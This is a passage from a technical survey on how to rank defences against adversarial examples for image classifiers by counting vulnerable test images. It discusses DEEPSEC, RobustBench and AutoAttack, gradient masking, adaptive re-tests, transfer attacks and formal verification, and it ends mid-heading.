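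DEEPSEC also contains a case where success rates are misleading but image counts are not. LLC is an attack that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, and ILLC repeats that step many times, which makes it much stronger. Against PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. Carlini found that the LLC rate covered only the 134 images on which LLC had fooled the undefended network, while the ILLC rate covered 1,000 images. ILLC therefore broke more images than LLC, 163 compared with about 52.

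Three other faults in DEEPSEC matter for anyone planning a similar comparison. Carlini ran its version of the fast gradient sign attack 16 times and got success rates with a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points, so many gaps between defences could be due to chance. Some of the perturbation budgets were so large that an attacker could turn any picture plain grey. Ling and colleagues also re-implemented PGD adversarial training with too small a network and 20 passes through the training data instead of 83. When one team re-implements every defence, the ranking partly measures how well the team rebuilt each one.

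### "Beware the Black-Box"

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) compared nine defences, nearly all with the same base network. As in the earlier tests of BUZz, the attacker does not know the defence's parameters and computes adversarial examples against a substitute network. In the adaptive version, the attacker first sends training images to the defended classifier and trains the substitute on the labels it returns, so the substitute imitates the defence. This meets part of the objection to DEEPSEC, because the attack now depends on the defence under test.

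The comparison uses a weaker attacker than the white-box one because some defences stop white-box attacks only by hiding the gradient, which shows which pixel changes would raise the loss. An attack through a substitute network does not need the defence's gradient, so it can still succeed against these defences.

For each defence they report the gain over having no defence:

gain = D − U,

where D is the percentage of adversarial examples that the defended classifier labels correctly and U is the same percentage for the undefended network. (They write V for U, which has nothing to do with the vulnerable count.) Under any one attack U is the same for all defences, so ranking them by gain gives the same order as ranking them by D. The subtraction does show whether a defence is better than nothing. It also makes gains hard to compare across attacks: if the undefended network already gets 99%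 right, no defence can gain more than one point.

On CIFAR-10, with an adaptive attacker who had all the training data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against every attack. The exceptions were BUZz, which gained 66.7 points with eight networks against one of the strongest attacks, and "The Odds are Odd", which gained 31.9. "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to copies of a picture and uses a statistical test on the resulting class scores to decide whether someone has tampered with it. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the two exceptions were BUZz again and BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations to each picture.

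BUZz had an advantage in this comparison because Mahmood had led the team that developed it, and the team had designed it for exactly this kind of attacker. Its gain also shrank against weaker attackers. The two-network version gained 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with only 1% of the training data.

Like V, the gain leaves out clean errors, but Mahmood and colleagues report the loss of clean accuracy next to it. The eight-network BUZz lost 17 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a version of BaRT with six transformations lost 15 on Fashion-MNIST. Every defence that gained more than 25 points also lost some clean accuracy. BaRT with ten transformations fell to about 48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and in most tests there it did worse under attack than a network with no defence.

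The study also could not keep every condition the same across defences. BaRT's transformations are random, so its clean accuracy varies by a few points between runs, as do its counts of clean errors and vulnerable images. Another defence, k-winner-take-all, replaces a component used throughout the network. Mahmood and colleagues ran it in a different software library from the undefended network, and they attribute its slightly lower clean accuracy to the library, not the defence.

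They left out adversarial training because it can be combined with almost any other defence and would have obscured what each one contributed. Their result therefore provides little evidence about today's leading defences, nearly all of which use adversarial training.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack follows the per-image rule because it runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images still unbroken. The final total is therefore the number of images that at least one attack broke, and the software prints this number as it runs. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, the classifier labels 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of those 46, which brings the vulnerable count to 19. That leaves 27 of the original 50, so the program reports a robust accuracy of 54%.

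To make the results comparable, Croce and colleagues restrict which classifiers may enter. They exclude three kinds:

- classifiers whose gradient with respect to the picture is generally zero, which gives most white-box attacks nothing to follow;
- classifiers that involve randomness;
- classifiers that run an optimisation procedure for every picture they label.

In their experience, such features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Excluding these features also reduces the number of defences that can be compared. At least four of the nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box* could not enter because they apply random changes to the picture.

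RobustBench also avoids DEEPSEC's problem with faulty copies, because it tests the networks that the developers trained. It publishes the AutoAttack result next to the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. RobustBench describes the best known figure as the one that matters. This figure is not quite a per-image result, because two evaluations that break different images would together break more than either one alone.

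In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L∞ budget of 8/255 listed 98 defences and one undefended network. The next table gives the number of vulnerable images for the top eight entries and four lower ones, based on the best known robust accuracy. "WideResNet" is a family of network designs, and "synthetic images" are artificial pictures added to the training data.

| Leaderboard rank | Defence | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Vulnerable images, V | Rank by lowest V |
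|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1,997 | 2 |
| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the network ranked 1 | 93.60% | 73.10% | 2,050 | 3 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8, 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | 2,152 | 4 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% | 2,220 | 5 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2,256 | 6 |
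| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 2,548 | 17 |
| 7 | MeanSparse, added to the network ranked 4 | 93.24% | 68.94% | 2,430 | 10 |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 2,717 | 27 |
| 12 | WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% | 2,264 | 7 |
| 92 | Five-layer network trained for provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 1,209 | 1 |
| 98 | ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 9,103 | 97 |
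| 99 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 9,478 | 99 |

The top five keep their relative order because their clean accuracies are within 0.6 points of one another. The two rankings soon diverge below that. MixedNUTS drops from 6th to 17th and adaptive smoothing from 8th to 27th. Both combine a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one, which adds many images that are labelled correctly until an attacker alters them. Compared with the fifth entry, MixedNUTS labels 194 more unaltered images correctly and has 98 fewer robust ones, so V is 292 higher. Most of that increase comes from images that the fifth entry gets wrong even without an attack, and it is hard to see why MixedNUTS should lose eleven places for them.

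The count is even more misleading for the network at rank 92, which has the fewest vulnerable images of all 99 entries but mislabels 5,527 of the 10,000 test images without any attack. At the bottom of the list, AutoAttack leaves neither ClusTR nor the undefended network with any robust images, so ClusTR has 375 fewer vulnerable images only because it mislabels 375 more images without an attack.

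The two leading entries also illustrate the problem of unequal effort. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal features, and its developers applied it to the network now ranked first. Under AutoAttack alone, the addition seems to help, cutting V from 1,997 to 1,832. A further attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, raised V to 2,050, slightly more than without MeanSparse. The same happened when the developers added MeanSparse to the fourth-ranked network and to the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard (a similar set of images with 100 classes). On CIFAR-100, V fell from 3,255 to 3,035 under AutoAttack, then rose to 3,288 under the further attack.

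The top-ranked defence therefore depends on whether the ranking uses AutoAttack accuracy or best known robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack figures for 186 RobustBench models and named MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, but MeanSparse is second on the best known figures. Only 16 of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack result. Some of the others may have withstood further attacks, and some may never have been tested against any.

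RobustBench does not fix the base network either, so it ranks trained networks rather than training methods. One method appears at ranks 12, 19 and 37 with 2,264, 2,412 and 2,885 vulnerable images, using the same 100 million synthetic images but a different network design each time. The 621-image range is more than twice the gap between the first and fifth entries. A fair comparison of training methods should use entries with the same network and the same extra data.

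Bunzel reports that 30 defended ImageNet models average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 4/255. That is 2,643 vulnerable images per 10,000, against 3,405 for the 98 CIFAR-10 defences. The lower count does not show that ImageNet defences are better, because the attack budget is half as large and the models misclassify more than twice as many clean images (2,688 per 10,000 against 1,251).

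Many of the leading ImageNet entries are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) needed models independent of two it had already used, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. It reports that seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models did not qualify, because they were those two networks, smaller variants of them, or models built on top of them. Models a place or two apart on such a list may therefore be versions of the same network.

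*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also argues that AutoAttack is too strong. It says that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so conspicuous that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered pictures, and that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a good reason not to treat V as a forecast of real incidents, but it is a weaker objection to the ranking. AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about a detector could search for changes that fool both it and the classifier.

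### Papers that report raw counts

Researchers seldom rank defences explicitly by the number of vulnerable images. The practice is mostly implicit, because AutoAttack computes the number and papers then publish percentages.

Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, come closer than most to ranking defences by the number of test images that remain vulnerable. Their defence, post-averaging, replaces the network's output for an image with the average of its outputs at many nearby points. They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and reported, in a column headed "#Adv", how many adversarial examples each attack successfully generated. They don't argue for reporting this number, but use it as the denominator of their "defence rate", the share of those examples that the defended network labels correctly.

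The undefended network labelled 3,626 of the unaltered pictures correctly, and PGD broke 3,621 of them. That second number counts the vulnerable images for the network without the defence. It is the same for both versions of post-averaging that Lin and colleagues tried, one with random nearby points and one with points chosen from the network's structure, so it cannot rank them.

The defence rates are 95.08% for the random version and 86.30% for the other, which leaves about 178 and 496 of the 3,621 altered pictures mislabelled. These are not counts of vulnerable pictures, because the defended network may mislabel some of the same pictures when they are unaltered. Under attack, the random version labelled only 71 fewer of the 5,000 pictures correctly, so between 71 and 178 went from a correct label to a wrong one. Lin and colleagues computed the altered pictures against the undefended network,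 as in DEEPSEC, so an attack on the defended network itself could make it mislabel many more.

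## Re-tests with stronger attacks

The number of images an attack breaks is only a lower bound on V, because a failed search does not prove that an image is safe. This is a bigger problem for a ranking than for a single figure. To show that defence A leaves fewer vulnerable images than defence B, a researcher needs a lower bound for B and a smaller upper bound for A. An attack can supply the lower bound, but the upper bound requires a mathematical proof.

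### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, which is like climbing a hill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot. This works on a smooth hill but not on a terraced one, where the ground is level almost everywhere, even if the top is only a few metres away. A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves the attack without a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them.

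An early defence called defensive distillation has this effect. It trains a network to give such extreme scores that a computer cannot reliably calculate the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy. An attack that compares the raw class scores avoids the problem. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran a self-adjusting version of PGD with cross-entropy, with a loss based on raw scores, and then with repairs suited to each defence. The table shows how many of 100 test images each defence still classified correctly.

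| Defence | Cross-entropy loss | Raw-score loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Deep neural rejection | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Using identical attack settings does not make a comparison between defences fair. When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, distillation looks nearly perfect and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* looks useless. When it uses the raw-score loss, the results are reversed. Neither defence actually protects more than a few images. These results are not a proper ranking, because the study mixed MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

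### Re-tests from 2018 to 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. The developers of each had argued that it resisted attackers with full knowledge of it. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues found three causes of masking and a way round each:

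- Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attack runs the defence normally but computes the gradient through a smooth stand-in for that step.
- Some defences apply random changes, so the gradient differs from run to run. The attack averages it over many runs.
- Some defences pass the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

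Thermometer encoding belongs to the first group. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth stand-in for the encoding and reduced this to 30%, which means 5,000 more vulnerable images in a test set of 10,000. Adversarial training alone kept about 47% to 50%. The combination probably did worse because the developers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

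The developers' own results had contained a warning. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, although the direct attack, which had more information, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not break more images.
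- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, showed how much an attack's success can depend on its loss function alone. They attacked several CIFAR-10 defences with 30 steps of ordinary PGD and then with 30 steps using Carlini and Wagner's raw-score loss.

These results do not include clean accuracies, but they still put limits on V. An image that survives an attack was almost certainly labelled correctly before the attack. If 72.3% of images survive PGD and none survive the second attack, at least 7,230 in every 10,000 are vulnerable.

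| Defence | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, raw-score loss | V per 10,000 as measured by PGD | V per 10,000 as measured with raw-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inhibition | 79.7% | 0.1% | at most 2,030 | 7,960 to 9,990 |
| Defensive distillation | 72.3% | 0.0% | at most 2,770 | 7,230 to 10,000 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 39.6% | 38.7% | at most 6,040 | 90 to 6,130 |

Under the second attack, adversarial training has the fewest vulnerable images whatever the clean accuracies were, but under PGD it has the most if its clean accuracy was above about 67%. Adversarially trained networks can also appear more robust than they are. In the same study, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network fell from 45.7% to 12.5% when the loss changed.

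By 2020 most developers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of each. They sent their findings to the developers of every defence. The developers of one did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

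One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

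Another was "The Odds are Odd", one of only two defences with a large gain on CIFAR-10 in *Beware the Black-Box*. Its statistical test flags pictures if the network is unusually confident about them or if adding noise easily changes their label. The developers had reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered pictures whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The final version of their attack fooled the classifier every time and the test detected none of the altered pictures, so every correctly labelled image was vulnerable. The gain in *Beware the Black-Box* may still hold, because that paper assumed an attacker who doesn't know the defence's parameters.

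Some of the masking was accidental. A third defence passed its scores through an exponential and then a logarithm. The two cancel out mathematically, but computing them makes the gradient unstable. Removing them was enough to break the defence.

No single attack strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which makes it hard to rank defences by running one program on all of them.

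### Checking the search itself

A stronger attack can show that an earlier count was too low, but somebody has to invent it first. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), proposed a way to expose a weak attack without having a better one. They alter the defended network so that adversarial examples must exist, and then see whether the attack finds them. For each test image the procedure is as follows:

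1. Make many random altered versions of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the versions inside the budget from those at its limit.
3. Confirm that the new layer separates them perfectly. Each version at the limit is now an adversarial example, since the network gives it a different label from the original image.
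4. Run the attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The developers' attacks scored below that mark for eleven of the thirteen published defences examined.

The clearest case was a defence by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken. The developers' attack scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues then found in the code that part of the network kept recalibrating itself during the attack. They fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%, which adds at least 5,915 vulnerable images per 10,000.

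The score does not measure how many vulnerable images an attack has missed. Planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a score of 0.04 doesn't mean that the true count is 25 times the measured one. Passing the test doesn't prove that the search was good either, since two flawed evaluations passed. One passed because the altered network was so easy to fool that random guessing usually worked. In the other, the attack code was sound, but the developers had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network never makes mistakes on the original images.

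Pintor and colleagues watch the attack while it runs. Their six indicators give a warning when:

- the gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it;
- the loss varies widely between almost identical pictures;
- the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later picture that isn't one;
- the loss is still improving when the attack stops;
- the altered picture fools a stand-in network but not the defence;
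- the attack fails even with no limit on the change.

The third warning concerns a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. When they reran the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the error caused the attack to discard adversarial examples it had already found for 23 of 100 images.

Pintor and colleagues also tested five defences from RobustBench. Even with no limit on how much an image could be changed, the attacks failed on two to five of the ten images tried for each defence, and they call these evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because they did not produce a better attack that lowered the five defences' accuracy. Still, the failures are a good reason to try other attacks before trusting small differences between the defences. They acknowledge that the absence of a warning proves little, since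 the indicators detect only known kinds of failure.

### More steps

Changing only the number of steps in an attack can change a ranking. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 42 vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features for other programs to use. They attacked each classifier with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD and recorded the survival rate, the share of correctly labelled images that were still labelled correctly under attack.

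For an encoder called ViT-B/16, the share of correctly labelled images that survived fell from 60.1% under the 10-step attack to 8.4% under the longer one. For another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all 42 encoders, the survival rate after 10 steps had essentially no correlation with the size of the fall (−0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1).

A separate check with a standard attack on 11 of the encoders shows a change of rank:

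| Encoder | Broken per 1,000 correctly labelled images, 10 steps | Broken per 1,000, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 260 | 443 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 393 | 420 |

These figures are attack success rates, so a ranking by V would also depend on how many images each encoder labels correctly.

The full PGD comparison took about 2 hours of graphics-processor time with 10 steps and 41 hours with 200, so Huang and colleagues looked for a sign in the short attack that survival would fall under the long one. They measured how much further ten steps push the classifier towards an error than a single step does, relative to what the initial gradient predicts. This quantity, which they call drift, had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the fall in survival. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points. A team with time to run the long attack on only eleven encoders would catch eleven of the seventeen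 by choosing those with the highest drift, but five by choosing those with the highest short-attack survival.

The 42 encoders were ordinary pretrained networks with no defence, so the result does not show that rankings of defences are this fragile. Huang and colleagues also tested four adversarially robust encoders and found no fall between 10 and 200 steps. But they had chosen a budget small enough for ordinary encoders to withstand the short attack, and it may have been too small to test the robust ones properly.

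### Examples made against another defence

Some comparisons, such as DEEPSEC, reuse the same adversarial images for every defence, so their counts depend on how well those images transfer to models they weren't made for. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't refute a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy.

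*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer within two families of defence, using 500 images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. Transfer was weak among four adversarially trained classifiers. A direct PGD attack succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of the images, depending on the classifier, but examples made on another of the four succeeded on only 5.8% on average. Against the most robust of the four, a ConvNeXt-B network, the direct attack succeeded on 71 images, while examples from another classifier succeeded on at most 11.

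Purifiers, which clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, gave a very different result. Wang and colleagues attacked one lightweight purifier and tried the altered pictures on eight others, with the same undefended classifier behind each. For comparison, they used plain PGD against the classifier alone. The published error rates include some clean errors, so they give only a range for V. The low end assumes that every clean error remained an error under attack, and the high end assumes that none did.

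| Purifier | Clean errors out of 500 | Vulnerable images found by plain PGD | Vulnerable images found by the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrastDiff | 23 | 2 to 25 | 267 to 290 |
| DiffPure | 24 | 6 to 30 | 294 to 318 |
| SSNI | 11 | 20 to 31 | 445 to 456 |
| MimicDiffusion | 38 | 86 to 124 | 366 to 404 |

SSNI clearly has fewer vulnerable images than MimicDiffusion under plain PGD, but clearly more under the transferred attack. The higher counts are still lower bounds, because the attack didn't use the purifier it was tested against.

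Wang and colleagues conclude that an attack that breaks one defence can work against its whole family. Their evidence is strong for purifiers but much weaker for adversarial training. The purifiers shared a classifier, which might have made transfer between them easy. Wang and colleagues reply that, with the same classifier, examples made through a simple averaging filter broke only 7.4% of images behind DiffPure, against 63.6% for examples made through the lightweight purifier. This shows that the choice of purifier matters a great deal, but an attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

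### A common attack or a common threat model

A ranking can use the same attack on every defence, or it can hold the threat model constant and let the attack vary. A common attack such as AutoAttack is easy to run, repeatable, and can't be tuned against a rival's defence. It can also be run on a hundred defences, which would hardly be feasible with hand-made attacks. But V is defined by what the threat model allows, and the threat model doesn't specify how the attacker searches. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence is no more robust if it only raises the computing time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten.

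Adaptive attacks give counts closer to V, but they make the ranking unfair in a different way. Their strength depends on the skill and patience of the people who design them, and developers have little incentive to break their own defences. Further attacks can only raise a defence's count, so a ranking based on adaptive attacks can favour defences that few people have tried to break.

Every defence should face both the same common attack, which sets a minimum count, and at least one attack designed for it under the same threat model. An image should count as vulnerable if any of these attacks succeeds on it. The designed attack should also pass a test in which it must find planted adversarial examples, and its designers should keep adding steps until the count stops rising.

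A small lead, such as 50 images, is weak evidence that one defence is more robust than another when both have had the same scrutiny, and hardly any evidence when the trailing defence has had far more. MeanSparse lost first place on RobustBench after a single further attack.

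## Counts settled by mathematical proof

A verifier is a program that can settle whether an image that survives an attack is safe. Given a trained network, a test image and a perturbation budget, it tries to either find an allowed change that causes an error or prove that none exists. If it succeeds on every test image, the number of vulnerable images is known exactly, rather than as a lower bound.

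### How a verifier decides one image

The verifier turns the question into constraints on unknown numbers, namely the pixel values of the altered picture and the output of every unit in the network:

1. Each pixel value lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
2. Each unit's output follows from the outputs of the layer before it.
3. Some wrong class gets a higher score than the true class.

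A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such numbers exist, the image is safe.

Solvers quickly handle the weighted sums that make up much of a network's arithmetic, but rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output y = max(x, 0), are harder. Bastani and colleagues wrote each ReLU as a choice between two cases, x < 0 with y = 0 and x ≥ 0 with y = x. They considered the exact problem intractable, so they searched only the region where no unit switches between cases.

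Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, kept the choice and gave it to a solver that allows some unknowns to be restricted to whole numbers. Suppose x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. They add an unknown a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ x − l × (1 − a).

Let l = −2 and u = 3. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second then gives x ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and the first then gives x ≥ 0. The four constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

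With n such units, there are 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, so the running time can grow exponentially. But many units cannot switch within the budget. Suppose x = 2p − 3q + 0.5, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible x is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4, so x is always positive and y equals x. The solver therefore doesn't need the binary variable a for this unit. This calculation is called interval arithmetic.

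### Exact counts on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier under an L∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained the network to make proofs of robustness easier. Of its 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 per image could switch between active and inactive within that budget. The verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, or about ten hours for all 10,000 test images.

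Mathematical proof showed that 95.62% of the 10,000 test images were safe and the other 4.38% were not robust. The 4.38% includes the 1.89% that the model misclassified without any attack, so the number of correctly classified images that remain vulnerable is V = 438 − 189 = 249. The same subtraction for PGD, which measured an error of 4.11%, gives 222, so PGD missed 27 vulnerable images.

PGD missed more vulnerable images under larger budgets. Each row of the next table describes a separate network with the same design, trained for the budget shown.

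| L∞ budget | Clean errors | V as measured by PGD | Exact V | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 189 | 222 | 249 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 423 | 531 | 645 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 1,140 | 1,130 | 1,439 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 2,613 | 1,309 | 2,285 | 43% |

The share of vulnerable images that PGD misses also differs between networks under the same budget. For a larger network trained in a similar way for a budget of 0.3, PGD gives V = 854, while the verifier puts V between 1,296 and 1,303. PGD therefore missed at least 34% of the vulnerable images, compared with 21% for the smaller network. By PGD's count, the larger network has 276 fewer vulnerable images than the smaller one, about twice the true difference of 136 to 143.

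Proofs can settle which of two networks has fewer vulnerable images even when some images remain undecided. The verifier reached its 20-minute time limit on about 300 images for an adversarially trained network with the same design as the first one. At a budget of 0.1, V for the adversarially trained network is between 325 and 625, so the first network, with 249, has fewer vulnerable images. The order by robust accuracy is still open, because the first network's 9,562 robust images fall within the adversarially trained network's range of 9,279 to 9,579.

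### How close attacks come to the true minimum

A verifier can also find an image's minimum adversarial distance by testing larger and smaller budgets to narrow it down. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to check Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each of ten MNIST images, they searched for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network and norm. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units.

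In the L∞ norm, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 searches on the undefended network. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained version, the verifier finished 81 searches, and the attack's distance averaged 0.211 against a true minimum of 0.193. The attack came within 11.6% of the minimum on average for both networks. In the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the average gap on the adversarially trained network was 6.3% over 64 finished searches.

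In many cases the gap was much larger than these averages, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because the attack had followed the gradient to a nearby solution that was not the best one. The gaps may also have been different in the searches that the verifier could not finish.

Overestimating an image's distance changes V only if the estimate exceeds the budget and the true distance does not. If an image's true distance is 0.095 and the attack finds 0.104, the image wrongly appears safe at a budget of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD failed far more often on images whose true distance was close to the budget. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust under PGD.

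### Certification as an upper bound

The verifiers described so far are complete, which means that they would decide every image if they had unlimited time. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they replace the exact constraints with looser ones. If even the looser constraints allow no error, the image is certified, but if they do allow one, the image may still be safe. The number of certified images therefore gives an upper bound:

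V ≤ N − clean errors − certified images.

Papers often report only the certified share. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, counts clean errors as uncertified, so readers have to subtract them before calculating the bound.

Randomised smoothing, a certification method that works on much larger networks, has the same limitation. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, labels each copy and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get the correct label, no change with an L2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this radius is about 0.32, so the picture is uncertified at an L2 budget of 0.5, although it may well be safe. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier,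 not the original network, and it holds only with a chosen high probability because p is estimated from a sample.

The bound depends on the verifier as well as the defence. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, applied two incomplete verifiers to one MNIST network. The first certified 14% of the images and the second 22%. Together they certified 36%, so the two sets of images must have barely overlapped. The upper limit on robust accuracy was 48%, which left the status of another 12% unknown. Results from several verifiers should be combined image by image, as with attacks, because one valid proof certifies an image even if every other verifier fails on it.

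### Ranking defences with undecided images

Suppose a team runs attacks and verifiers on two defences with the same 10,000 test images:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean errors | 100 | 150 |
| Proved vulnerable | 700 | 800 |
| Proved safe | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Undecided | 300 | 50 |
| Range of V | 700 to 1,000 | 800 to 850 |

The order of A and B is undetermined because their ranges overlap. A has between 700 and 1,000 vulnerable images, and B has between 800 and 850, where the lower number counts successful attacks and the upper number is the certified bound. Ranking by successful attacks would put A first and ranking by the certified bound would put B first, but neither ranking is justified.

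The team can settle the ranking without deciding every image. If it proves 201 of A's undecided images safe, A can have at most 799 vulnerable images and is certain to rank first. If it finds adversarial examples for 151 of the undecided images, A has at least 851 vulnerable images and B is certain to rank first.

The same situation occurs in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for whole test sets, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. The following ranges for CIFAR-10 are calculated from the published accuracies and timeouts, assuming that no image misclassified without alteration timed out, since the unaltered image is already an example of a wrong label.

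| L∞ budget | Network | Clean errors | Undecided | Range of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven-layer | 1,646 | 658 | 1,092 to 1,750 |
| 2/255 | Wide seven-layer | 1,463 | 1,433 | 1,076 to 2,509 |
| 8/255 | Seven-layer | 4,281 | 134 | 2,036 to 2,170 |
| 8/255 | Wide seven-layer | 4,226 | 132 | 2,182 to 2,314 |

At 2/255 the ranges overlap, so nobody can say which network has fewer vulnerable images. Checking the wide network's undecided images alone took more than 16 days of computing time. At 8/255 the ordinary network has at least 12 fewer vulnerable images.

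### The scale of exact verification in 2026

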